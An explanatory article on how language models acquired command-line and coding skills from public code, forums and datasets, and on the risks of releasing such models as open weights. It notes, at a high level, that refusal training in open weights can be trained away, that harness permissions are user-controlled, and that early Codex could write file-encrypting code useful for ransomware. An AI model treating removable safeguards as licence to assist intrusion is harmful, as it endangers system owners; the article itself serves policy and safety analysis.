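# How language models learned to program and use the command line, and what that means for releasing open weights

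## Shells, model training and open weights: the basics

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing. Those collections include a lot of code, so the models learned to write code as well as prose. As of 2026, the leading models also operate computers. They issue typed commands, receive the output, and continue until the task is done. Server administrators and many of the people who break into servers work in much the same way.

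Some developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access to them. Others publish the model as a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. Whether it is wise to publish a model that is skilled at the command line depends partly on where that skill came from, and on whether anyone can remove the abilities that help attackers and leave the rest. Discussing these questions requires some terms from system administration and machine learning.

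### The command line

A shell is a program that takes typed text commands and has the operating system carry them out. The terminal is the window where the user types them. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that work through commands, distinguishes the terminal, which moves text in and out, from the shell, which interprets it.

A command usually starts with the name of a program. Options come next, often written as a hyphen and a letter, and change how the program behaves. The files or directories to work on come after the options. For example, `ls -l /home` runs ls, which lists files, on the directory /home, and `-l` selects the long format. When a program ends, it returns a number called its exit status. Zero normally means success and anything else means failure, so another program can check the result without parsing the output.

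GNU's *What is a shell?*, a page from the manual for the widely used Bash shell, describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. The language includes variables, loops and conditions. A user can put commands in a text file, called a script, and then run the script as a command. The manual also distinguishes interactive use, where the input comes from a keyboard, from non-interactive use, where it comes from a file or a string of characters. Any software that can pass a string to a shell can therefore use it without a person, keyboard or screen.

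Programmers keep their scripts and larger programs in repositories, which hold a project's files and a record of the changes to them. Sites such as GitHub host huge numbers of public repositories. When programmers get stuck, they turn to programming forums, which are websites or mailing lists where one person describes a problem and others reply, often with a command or a few lines of code to copy.

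### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

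The probabilities depend on the model's weights. A modern model consists of layers of connected nodes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a weight as the strength of one connection. Large models have billions of weights, and training means adjusting them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of that adjustment. The model works through a very large collection of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. For a text of N tokens, the usual measure of error is

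L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is the average, over all positions in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This negative logarithm is about 0.69 for a token with a predicted probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. Nobody has to label the text or explain what a command is. If the weights capture that a certain sorting command tends to follow a certain disk-usage command, L goes down on pages about disk space. Learning longer patterns, such as an answer that follows a question, also lowers L.

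Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it uses worked examples or rewards to shape what the model does. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an OpenAI engineering post, describes one kind of worked example, a step-by-step record of how to use a software tool and what effect each step had. In training by reward, the model attempts a task and a program scores the attempt, for instance by running tests. Pretraining and post-training generally change the same weights, so anyone who receives the finished weights gets the result of both stages and can continue training from there.

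### One command, taken apart

Suppose a web server stops accepting uploads because its disk is full, and someone asks a model to find out what is using the space. The model writes:

```
du -ah /var/log | sort -rh | head -n 5
```

On Linux, the operating system of most servers, programs keep logs in the directory /var/log. Logs are running records of what the programs have done, and they grow until something trims them. The vertical bars are pipes, which pass the output of the program on the left to the program on the right.

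The first program, du, reports the space that a set of files needs, according to its GNU manual page, *du*. By default it lists only directories. The option -a adds a line for every file, and -h prints sizes with a unit letter, such as M for mebibytes (1,048,576 bytes each).

The second program puts the lines in order. It needs its own -h, because a plain numerical sort looks at the digits and ignores the letter, which would rank a file of 508K above one of 64M. With -h, as GNU's manual for sort explains, 1023M comes before 1G, as it should. The option -r reverses the order so that the largest sizes come first. Finally, head -n 5 keeps the first five lines and drops the rest. On an imaginary server the result might be:

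```
9.6G  /var/log
9.1G  /var/log/nginx
9.0G  /var/log/nginx/access.log.1
412M  /var/log/syslog.1
96M   /var/log/kern.log
```

These lines overlap because the figure for a directory includes everything beneath it. The first line is the total for /var/log, and the second is mostly the file on the third. Adding up the column would give nearly three times the real amount. The useful line is the third, an old log from the web server program nginx. The command covers only /var/log, so if something elsewhere had filled the disk, these five lines would not show it.

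A model could have learned different things about this command from several kinds of public text. Manual pages define the options one by one but rarely explain when to use them together. Copies are common online; DESY, a German research centre, hosts one of the sort manual.

Forum posts give examples of when to use a command. In February 2009 a user of a Linux mailing list asked for a quick way to find out which files had filled the disk. In *disk full*, Sharpe (2009) replied with `du -x / | sort -n` and noted that the last name printed is the largest. For a next-token predictor, the exchange is a single piece of text in which a command follows a problem described in plain English. A model that learns to continue such text learns much of what it needs to answer the question.

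Public code includes examples of these commands used together. *Where has all the disk space gone?* (ryankanno, 2012) is a single line posted to GitHub that joins du, sort and head. Tutorials include similar lines. *Find Large Files in Linux* gives `du -ah /* 2>/dev/null | sort -rh | head -n 10`, which differs from the model's line only in the directory, the number of results and an instruction to discard error messages. TecMint's *How to Find Most Used Disk Space Directories and Files in Linux* has a version for the top five entries under /home. People also copy these lines from one another. *Sort contents of a directory with human readable output* (2013), a post on a command-sharing site, credits its one-liner to a thread on the forum Server Fault.

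Kumar's *How to sort du -h command output by size* includes a sample of what the computer prints in response to the commands, with the largest file at 15M, the next entry at 7.2M and so on down. Text like this shows both the command and its output.

None of these pages contains the model's exact line, but a model that has learned from many near-copies can still produce it by fitting the familiar pattern to a new directory and number. The command alone cannot show which of the pages, if any, contributed to a particular model.

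### From text predictor to terminal agent

So far the model has only written a line of text, and nothing has happened to the server. As Xu and colleagues put it, "On its own, a model can only propose shell commands." Running them requires a harness, the software around a model that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. The harness first assembles a prompt, which holds the user's request, general instructions, a list of the available tools (including a shell) and a few facts such as the current directory. Software turns the prompt into tokens, and the model produces new tokens, which form either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the command and its output to the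 end of the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no further request. In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to README.md, and the model first requests `cat README.md`. This command prints the file, and the harness adds the contents to the next prompt.

On the server with the full disk, the loop might run like this. The five lines of output go into the prompt. The model's next command prints the end of the large nginx log, which contains the same failed request many thousands of times. The next command tries to compress the file but fails with the error "No space left on device", because the compression program has to write a new copy before it removes the old one. The error message also goes into the prompt. The model's next output might be a question to the user about whether to delete the file. If the user says yes, one command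 deletes it and another checks how much space is free.

In this design the model keeps no record from one step to the next. Codex sends the whole history again with each request, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together. Harnesses stay within this limit in several ways. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. OpenAI's hosted shell tool, which Xu and colleagues describe, can cap a command's output by keeping the beginning and the end and marking the gap. In the example, `head -n 5` limits the output within the command itself, since `du -a` on a busy server can print thousands of lines.

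A language model in such a loop is a terminal agent. It issues shell commands, reads their output and continues until a task is finished. Bin and colleagues count a system as a terminal agent for a given kind of work only if running commands is the main way the work advances, the output shapes what the system does next, and taking the terminal away would materially change the work. This excludes a model that writes one script and stops, and a chat program that is merely started from a terminal.

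A terminal agent reads and writes only text. Program output, error messages, logs and exit codes all reach it as characters, close to the form a language model already handles. A text predictor therefore needs no new kind of input to work at a command line. An agent that works through windows and buttons has to find out what is on the screen, typically from an image or a description of the page's structure. If a model's training text includes enough commands and enough of what computers print in reply, the model has already trained on the kind of text it will work with.

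That explains why the step from writing about computers to operating them could be short. But Bin and colleagues say a competent terminal agent also has to do things like keep track of changes, check results, recover from failures and stay within its permissions, and a model can have the right format and still be bad at all of these. OpenAI's shell tool requires a model trained to propose shell commands, GPT-5.2 or later.

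### Open and closed weights

The weights hold what a model learned in training, and a developer can keep them private or release them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines closed-weight models as those that users can reach only through an interface the developer controls, and open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

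A developer can publish a model's weights but keep back the training data and code, so open weights are not the same as open source. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places releases on a spectrum, from models that never leave the company, through paid access over the internet, to the full publication of weights, data and code. For misuse, the important step is making the weights downloadable.

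Before a model's weights are released, every request passes through computers that the developer controls or at least supervises. The developer can monitor requests, ban accounts that look like attackers', and update its filters or the model when someone finds a way around them. It can also withdraw the model. After the release, it can do none of this for copies that other people hold. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it, and taking down the download page doesn't disable existing copies. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its customers, but they can avoid this by running the model on their own computers.

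Some protection is built into the weights, chiefly the post-training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two of the company's open-weight models, says that a determined attacker could train the refusals away and that OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. The models came with a usage policy, which sets out what users may do but cannot stop a program from running.

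The harness offers little extra control. Codex CLI can confine commands to certain directories or require a person's approval, but software on the user's machine enforces those limits. Codex CLI's source code is public, and Bolin notes that a user can point it at any service that implements the same interface as OpenAI's. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can therefore run it in an existing harness and choose the permissions.

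Permanence is also much of what makes open weights attractive. According to AISI, an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to the provider, adapt it to its own tasks, and rely on it because no provider can change or discontinue it. A model that nobody can switch off is useful to a hospital, but also to a criminal. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights.

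### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that language models able to write functional code also help create malware, which is software built to do damage or gain unauthorised access. AISI considers all of cyber security a dual-use domain.

The disk-space command is one of the more harmless shell commands. Other routine commands list the users on a machine, show which programs accept connections from outside, or search files for passwords that someone left there by mistake. Administrators run these commands to find and fix weaknesses, and intruders run the same commands to get further into a system. The two uses differ only in who is typing and whether they have permission, and a model's weights don't contain that information.

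## 2018 to 2024: public repositories and forums become training data

### Commands collected by hand

Researchers were pairing English requests with shell commands before large language models could produce such commands. *NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of these pairs, including a request for the five largest files under the current directory, matched with `du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5`. The researchers built it so that programs could learn to translate English into Bash, with the long-term aim of letting anyone operate a computer by typing English.

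Ten hired freelancers who knew shell scripting searched forums, tutorials, blogs and course materials for commands. They copied each command and either copied a description from the page or wrote their own. The description had to fit in one sentence and the command on one line. Each freelancer collected about 50 command-description pairs an hour.

This produced 12,609 pairs. Cleaning scripts then removed commands that broke the syntax rules or contained anything outside the project's scope, such as loops, variable assignments or embedded Python. That left 9,305 pairs, of which 8,090 went into training.

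The models were small neural networks of a type then common in machine translation. Many different commands can do the same job, and no general procedure can decide whether two Bash commands are equivalent, so three freelancers judged every answer by hand. The best system could copy pieces of the request into the command. Its first answer was entirely correct 36% of the time and had the correct programs and options 49% of the time, counting answers with wrong file names or numbers.

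The most common cause of error was a request that needed a program or option the model had rarely seen. The program find, which searches for files, appeared 6,268 times in the dataset, while the 52 least common programs together appeared 984 times. Some of this imbalance came from an early pilot that collected only find commands. Examples of the rarer programs were also harder to collect, and describing them took more expertise.

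At 50 pairs an hour, the whole dataset represents only about 250 hours of work, but covering the rest of the command line would have taken much more. Lin and colleagues counted over 250 Bash utilities, with outside developers regularly adding others, and their dataset covered only 135 of them, in single-line commands. At the same speed, a million pairs would have taken 20,000 hours. The pairs also left out each command's output, which a terminal agent has to read.

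Lin and colleagues knew that forums, where programmers post code next to questions, were a much larger source. Other researchers had already extracted over 100,000 pairs of text and code from such material automatically. But the pairs were only loosely matched, and Lin and colleagues considered them unfit for direct training. They suggested that unlabelled commands and Linux manual pages might help with the rare cases. Next-token prediction, which needs no labels, made the matching problem much less important.

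The 36% is out of date, as are the other pre-2025 scores below. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 200 tasks reconstructed from recordings of real terminal sessions, and the best model passed 62.5%. Comparing the two percentages directly would understate the progress, because each NL2Bash task required one line, whereas the *TerminalWorld* tasks come from a collection in which some workflows run to more than 50 steps.

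### GPT-3 and the Pile

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, mostly on web pages and books. It did not gather a separate code dataset, but the model could still write plausible code, presumably because many web pages contain some. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group that published its models and data, then deliberately included code in a public training dataset. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives GPT-3's ability to write code without a separate code dataset as the reason.

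The Pile has 22 parts and a total size of 825 gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 billion bytes each). Three of the parts matter most here:

| Part of the Pile | Size | Passes per training round | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories | 95.2 GiB | 1 | 7.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 32.2 GiB | 2 | 5.1% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 5.5 GiB | 2 | 0.9% |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, the best-known forum for programmers. It also has sites on gardening and Buddhism, so only part of the 32 GiB is about computers. Gao and colleagues included the data to improve question answering in general.

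The chat logs come from public channels about Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Gao and colleagues included them as samples of spontaneous live conversation. But people use these channels to get help installing, configuring and repairing Linux machines, so the logs probably also taught models something about system administration. Like forum threads, the logs include people's reports of what happened when they tried a suggestion, which NL2Bash lacks.

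### Codex

OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from short descriptions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took GPT models with up to 12 billion weights and trained them further on code alone. They called the result Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for its command-line agent. A version of the 2021 model powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

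The team collected the data in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. They kept only Python files under 1 MB and dropped exact copies, which left 179 GB. They also removed files that were probably machine-generated, files with very long lines, and files with few letters or digits. The remaining 159 GB covered a large share of all public Python on GitHub. None of these filters checked what a program was for, although the team knew that GitHub contains malicious programs.

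Training ran for 100 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues had expected a model already trained on English to end up better at following English descriptions than one trained on code from scratch. To their surprise, it learned faster but performed no better in the end. They suggested that the size of the code dataset explained this. If so, the comments and descriptions inside Python files contain enough English for a model to learn how requests relate to programs.

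To measure the result, the team wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a docstring, which describes what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs it against an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained answers to many public ones. For example, more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

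Earlier work had usually scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference answer. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than working ones did. Running the code avoids this problem and removes the need for the human judges NL2Bash relied on.

### How pass@k works

A model chooses tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers have the model make n attempts at a problem, count the number c that pass, and calculate

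pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random include no success, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures and 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, so the fraction is 21/252, or about 0.083, and pass@5 is 0.92. A shortcut that uses only the success rate of 0.30 gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and they used the formula above with 200 attempts per problem.

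Their results on HumanEval included these:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex (300 million) | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex (2.5 billion) | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

GPT-3 scored 0%. GPT-J, an open model that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, did far better than GPT models of similar size, which scored close to zero. This fits the idea that the Pile's GitHub and forum text helped, although the dataset differs from GPT-3's in many other ways. The smallest Codex model in the table had a twentieth as many weights as GPT-J and slightly outperformed it on a single attempt.

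Chen and colleagues also trained a version called Codex-S on functions more like those in the test. About 10,000 training problems came from programming contests and interview practice sites. Another 40,000 or so came from open-source projects that run their tests automatically. For these, the team followed the build and test commands in each project's configuration files and recorded every function's inputs and outputs. Many of the functions were building blocks of command-line utilities. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the test problems on one attempt and 77.5% at least once in 100 attempts.

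High scores at k = 100 depend on a way to pick the working program out of the failures. Unit tests can do this, but a programmer who wants one suggestion usually has no tests ready. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt that Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, it was correct 44.5% of the time.

The models also struggled when a description chained several simple steps together, and each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of the problems than the largest Codex model. HumanEval covers only Python, so its scores are weak evidence of shell skill.

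HumanEval scores rose quickly after that. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists single-attempt scores of 47.0% for code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, and 69.5% for a version of Meta's open-weight coding model Code Llama that the company Phind had trained further. The survey also warns that different papers report different scores for the same model.

### OpenAI's view of misuse in 2021

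Chen and colleagues also tested Codex for security risks and concluded that the models did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". Codex was bad at writing complete malicious programs and struggled with injection attacks, in which an attacker slips commands into the input of a database or shell. But it easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a directory and its subdirectories. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for money, needs such code, and so do some ordinary backup tools.

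The researchers found no case in which Codex outperformed simple rule-based scanning tools at finding vulnerabilities. However, they expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as a missing permission check, which these tools tend to miss. Training on code gave Codex no advantage over an ordinary language model in writing phishing messages.

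Chen and colleagues made one possible exception, for malware that keeps changing its code while doing the same thing. Antivirus software often recognises malware by comparing it with known samples, and a model can write the same program in many different ways. The researchers thought usage limits and abuse monitoring could manage this threat in the near term but might not keep up as models improved. Developers can't apply either measure to weights that people run on their own machines.

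The team also watched online forums for criminal interest. They found people keen to train models on code, but no mention of using language models for malware. The enthusiasm centred on freely available models, and the team recommended continued monitoring.

Some of the danger came from the training data. In tests, Codex frequently used clearly insecure settings when prompted to generate encryption keys, and larger models were not reliably better. Public repositories contain a lot of insecure code, and a next-token predictor learns to reproduce it.

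### The Stack

OpenAI did not release the Codex data. BigCode, a collaboration led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face, set out to build a dataset that anyone could inspect. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version. BigCode downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories containing 51.8 billion files, but only about one in ten files was unique.

Kocetkov and colleagues then kept only code under permissive licences, which let others copy, change and redistribute it with few conditions. They excluded code under copyleft licences, such as the GPL, because many supporters of copyleft object to the use of such code in training. Copyleft licences generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Their software found no licence in more than 80% of repositories, so the filter reduced the data for 30 popular languages from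 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB.

Next they removed near-duplicates, which are files that differ only slightly. A quick fingerprinting method grouped files that were likely to be similar, and the team then compared them by Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two files share, divided by the number that occur in either. Two files with 100 distinct elements between them, 90 of them shared, score 0.9. The threshold for near-duplicates was 0.85. Removing near-duplicates eliminated 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and more than half of their total size. Shell scripts fell from 8.7 GB to 4.0 GB. The comparison covers whole files, so a popular one-line command can still appear in thousands of otherwise different scripts.

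Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on different versions of the Python data. Removing near-duplicates improved the results in every experiment. Models trained only on permissively licensed code matched the published scores of Codex and another model of the same size. Models trained on code under all licences beat those scores by a large margin, so restricting the data to permissive licences lowered performance.

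### StarCoder and the share of shell scripts

BigCode used the dataset to train StarCoder, an open-weight model with 15.5 billion weights. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, published the full list of what went into it, which makes it possible to see how much of the training text had to do with running computers:

| Kind of text | Number of items | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
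| Shell scripts | 2.2 million | 0.40% |
| PowerShell scripts (mostly Windows) | 268,000 | 0.15% |
| Makefiles (build instructions) | 657,000 | 0.17% |
| Dockerfiles (container instructions) | 572,000 | 0.06% |
| YAML (often configuration) | 4.0 million | 0.13% |
| Python | 12.9 million | 7.9% |
| Markdown (often documentation) | 21.0 million | 9.8% |
| GitHub issues | 30.9 million | 7.1% |
| Git commits (recorded changes) | 7.7 million | 4.2% |
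| Notebooks | 1.6 million | 1.7% |

A container is an isolated package that holds a program and the files it needs, and a Dockerfile lists the steps for building one. The first five rows are the most closely tied to system administration and together make up about 0.9% of the mix.

The team had not tried to teach the model system administration. They sampled most languages in proportion to how much code existed, but left out configuration languages such as Puppet, which administrators use to describe how a machine should be set up. They sampled YAML as if there were only 1 GB of it, so that the model would learn the format without memorising the data.

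StarCoder's base model trained on a trillion tokens, so even a 0.4% share comes to roughly 4 billion tokens of shell script, counting text repeated during training. By comparison, all the commands in NL2Bash amount to about 72,000 tokens.

Commands also appear outside shell scripts. Markdown documentation often includes the commands for installing a program. In GitHub issues, users report problems with a project, often including the command and the error message, and others suggest fixes. Li and colleagues mostly kept issue conversations between two or more people. They cut the middle out of long comments but kept the last 20 lines, where the error in a pasted log often appears. Notebooks mix explanation, code and output, and the team kept these in their original order for some notebooks.

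Li and colleagues did not count the commands inside these other texts, so we can't tell from the table how much each source contributed to shell skill. My best guess is that the model learned syntax and common combinations of commands from scripts, and learned which command suits which problem from issues and documentation.

StarCoder matched or outperformed code-cushman-001, an OpenAI model that had scored 33.5% on HumanEval. BigCode released the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. BigCode also let developers check whether their code was in the dataset and ask for its removal. By the time the team processed the data, 44 people had opted out.

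### The second version

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, built a dataset from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code. The training set had more than 900 billion unique tokens, four times as many as the first StarCoder's, and covered 619 programming languages.

Much of the extra code could be included because the team began accepting files with no licence, though it still excluded copyleft and commercially licensed code. The team also added pull requests, in which programmers propose changes and others review them, along with more notebooks and code documentation.

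The shell scripts in the training data grew to 13.5 GB, about 0.7% of the code in the 32 popular languages that Lozhkov and colleagues list. They also removed malicious code, an early case of filtering data for safety as well as quality. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, still treats The Stack v2 as the industry standard.

### Fill-in-the-middle training

A model that predicts the next token can use only the text before that token. This is a handicap when a programmer wants to add a line in the middle of a file, because the lines below often determine what the new one has to do. Li and colleagues trained StarCoder with fill-in-the-middle, a method Bavarian and colleagues introduced in 2022.

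The method changes the order of the training text and leaves the model's basic design alone. Software cuts a document at two random points into a beginning, a middle and an end. It then moves the middle to the back and adds special markers to show which part is which. Take this script:

```
cd /srv/app
tar -czf backup.tar.gz data
cp backup.tar.gz /mnt/backups
```

The first line changes directory, the second packs the data folder into a compressed archive, and the third copies the archive elsewhere. If the cuts fall around the second line, the model trains on the first line, then the third, then the second. It reads the line that copies backup.tar.gz before it has to predict the tar command, so it can work out the archive's name.

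The model still predicts one token after another, and the error measure L still applies. Developers normally leave some documents in their original order so that the model can also continue text. When someone later uses the model in an editor, the editor sends it the text above and below the cursor in the same rearranged form, and the model writes the text that goes between them.

### Fewer public questions

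Posting on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many programmers now ask a chatbot or coding assistant instead. Lozhkov and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot alone had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers by the end of January 2024.

Chen and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2021. They thought programmers might ask Codex questions instead of searching the web. They also pointed out that a model might not know about software packages released after its training data was collected.

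Later models can learn from public forum threads, but private conversations with an assistant normally leave no public page to learn from. This matters little for old tools like du and sort, because existing datasets already contain years of discussion about them. New tools may have much less public discussion, although people still report problems with them on GitHub.

Developers of terminal agents have looked for other sources. Chu and colleagues collected 80,870 recordings from asciinema, a site where people share text recordings of their terminal sessions, including commands and output. Only 9,492 passed their filters for quality, privacy and reproducibility, and these yielded 1,530 working tasks. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, describe real terminal data as often scarce or proprietary. They had one of Google's Gemini models invent practice tasks instead, and ended up with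 13,565.

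## 2022 to 2026: experiments on what code data teaches a model

The list of StarCoder's training files doesn't show which of them taught the model to write a working command. Researchers can investigate this by changing the data and seeing how the model changes, or by tracing an answer back to the documents that influenced it. Most of this work tests Python and reasoning in English, and there is much less evidence about the shell.

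### Ablation and attribution

An ablation compares models that differ in one part of their training data. For example, a researcher might train one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset without forum threads, then give both the same test. If the second model is worse at turning requests into commands, the threads probably helped.

The researcher also has to decide what to replace the removed data with. A model trained without the forum threads reads less text overall and might do worse for that reason alone. Many studies therefore keep the total number of tokens fixed and enlarge the other parts of the mix, so they measure the effect of replacing one kind of data with others. If code is 20% of the mix and the researcher removes it, every other part grows by a quarter, and a better mathematics score might come from the extra mathematics data.

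Each ablation needs at least one newly trained model. Attribution works with a model that already exists, and estimates how much each training document raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer. One common method, the influence function, scores a document z against an answer a:

I(z, a) = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the error measure used in training. ∇L(z) lists, for each weight, how fast the error on the document changes as that weight changes, and ∇L(a) is the same list for the answer. H is a matrix of second derivatives describing how the overall training error curves around the finished weights. If the score is positive, counting the document slightly more in training would have made the answer more probable.

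Here is an example for a model with only two weights, ignoring H. If the answer's list is (1, 1), a forum post with the list (2, 1) scores 1×2 + 1×1 = 3, and a cake recipe with the list (−1, 1) scores 0. In a real model, each list has billions of entries and H has the square of that number, so researchers have to approximate.

The score estimates the effect of a small change to a single document. Popular commands appear online in thousands of near-copies. Losing one copy would hardly change the model, so every copy can get a low score even if together they taught the model the command.

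*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) is an attribution study whose title is its conclusion. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do a kind of task, rather than of separate facts. If the same is true of shell commands, which is an extrapolation from reasoning, a forum post about a full disk would also help a model with storage problems that nobody had posted about.

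### Adding code to the training mix

For *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, each with either 470 million or 2.8 billion weights. They took ordinary text from a public collection, after removing the GitHub and Stack Exchange data, and most of their code from The Stack. They tested the models on 11 sets of reasoning questions in English, two sets of general-knowledge questions, and two sets of Python problems, including HumanEval.

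These are the average scores of the smaller models after training on 400 billion tokens:

| Training recipe | Text tokens | Code tokens | Reasoning | Knowledge | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 billion | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Half text, half code throughout | 200 billion | 200 billion | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Half and half, then mostly text | 280 billion | 120 billion | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
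| Code, then mostly text | 180 billion | 220 billion | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

The paper's headline figures come from the third recipe. Compared with text alone, it improved reasoning by 8.2% and knowledge by 4.2%, and it multiplied the Python score by 12, though only from 0.4 to 4.8. The larger models scored higher overall, and the recipes compared with one another in much the same way.

The order of the training data mattered a great deal. The model in the last row scored 15.5 in Python after training on its first 200 billion tokens, all code. After another 200 billion tokens, 90% of them text, its score fell to 4.1. A model can evidently lose much of a skill when its later training contains little of the relevant data.

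Aryabumi and colleagues also varied the share of code, training six models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each. Python scores rose steadily with the share of code. Reasoning scores were highest at 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model, and fell sharply somewhere beyond 75%. Knowledge scores fell with every increase and were 31% below the text-only model at 75% code.

Data quality also had a large effect. Replacing 10% of the training data for a model trained only on web code with computer-generated Python problems and formally verified solutions raised Python scores by 44.9% and reasoning scores by 9%. The verified set held only 3.2 billion tokens. Because the coding tests were also in Python, the result shows the value of clean data that resembles the test, but is weaker evidence about other languages.

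The last experiments tested cooldown, a short final phase in which developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and give the model more of the best data. The team used 40 billion tokens for this phase. Cooldown without code did not improve reasoning or Python performance. When code made up 20% of the data, reasoning improved by 3.6%, knowledge by 10.1% and Python performance by 20%.

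The cooldown results also weaken the headline claim about reasoning. The text-only model read 8 billion tokens of code during its cooldown, about 2% of its training, and then scored 54.1 in reasoning. The model in the third row of the table scored 54.9, the half-and-half model 53.2 and the code-first model 52.1. Most of the early advantage had gone, even though these three models had read far more code. A little code at the end may do nearly as much for reasoning as a lot of code at the start. It did less for programming, where the text-only model scored 4.4 and the others between 5.8 and 8.4.

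### Removing standalone programs

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Fang and colleagues disputed the idea that code improves reasoning in general. They built a 10-trillion-token collection and divided it into seven parts, two of which contained code. The first, Code, held standalone functions, scripts and program segments, mostly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. The second, Code-NL (for "natural language"), held documents that mix code with ordinary writing, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and Markdown files.

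They then trained one set of models on all the data, one without the standalone code and one without the mathematics, replacing what they removed with more of the remaining data. Some models were ordinary networks with 1 or 5 billion weights, and others were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks.

The full collection contains 10 trillion tokens, but each model trained on far fewer. The published settings give 24,000 training steps of 2,048 text sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. Even if each sequence were 8,192 tokens long, the total would be about 400 billion tokens, the same as in the main Aryabumi experiments.

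Removing standalone code badly hurt programming. On HumanEval, the model with 5 billion weights fell from 48.8% to 25.0%, and the one with 1 billion fell from 24.4% to 2.4%. The larger model still solved a quarter of the problems without having read any standalone programs, so it must have learned to program from the mixed pages and whatever code the other parts contained.

The drop in reasoning scores varied by task. In the main comparison, the model with standalone code scored about 2% lower on two tests of everyday common sense and averaged 14.4% lower in mathematics. Most of the mathematics gap came from difficult problems. The two models were nearly equal on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but the model with code scored 47% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

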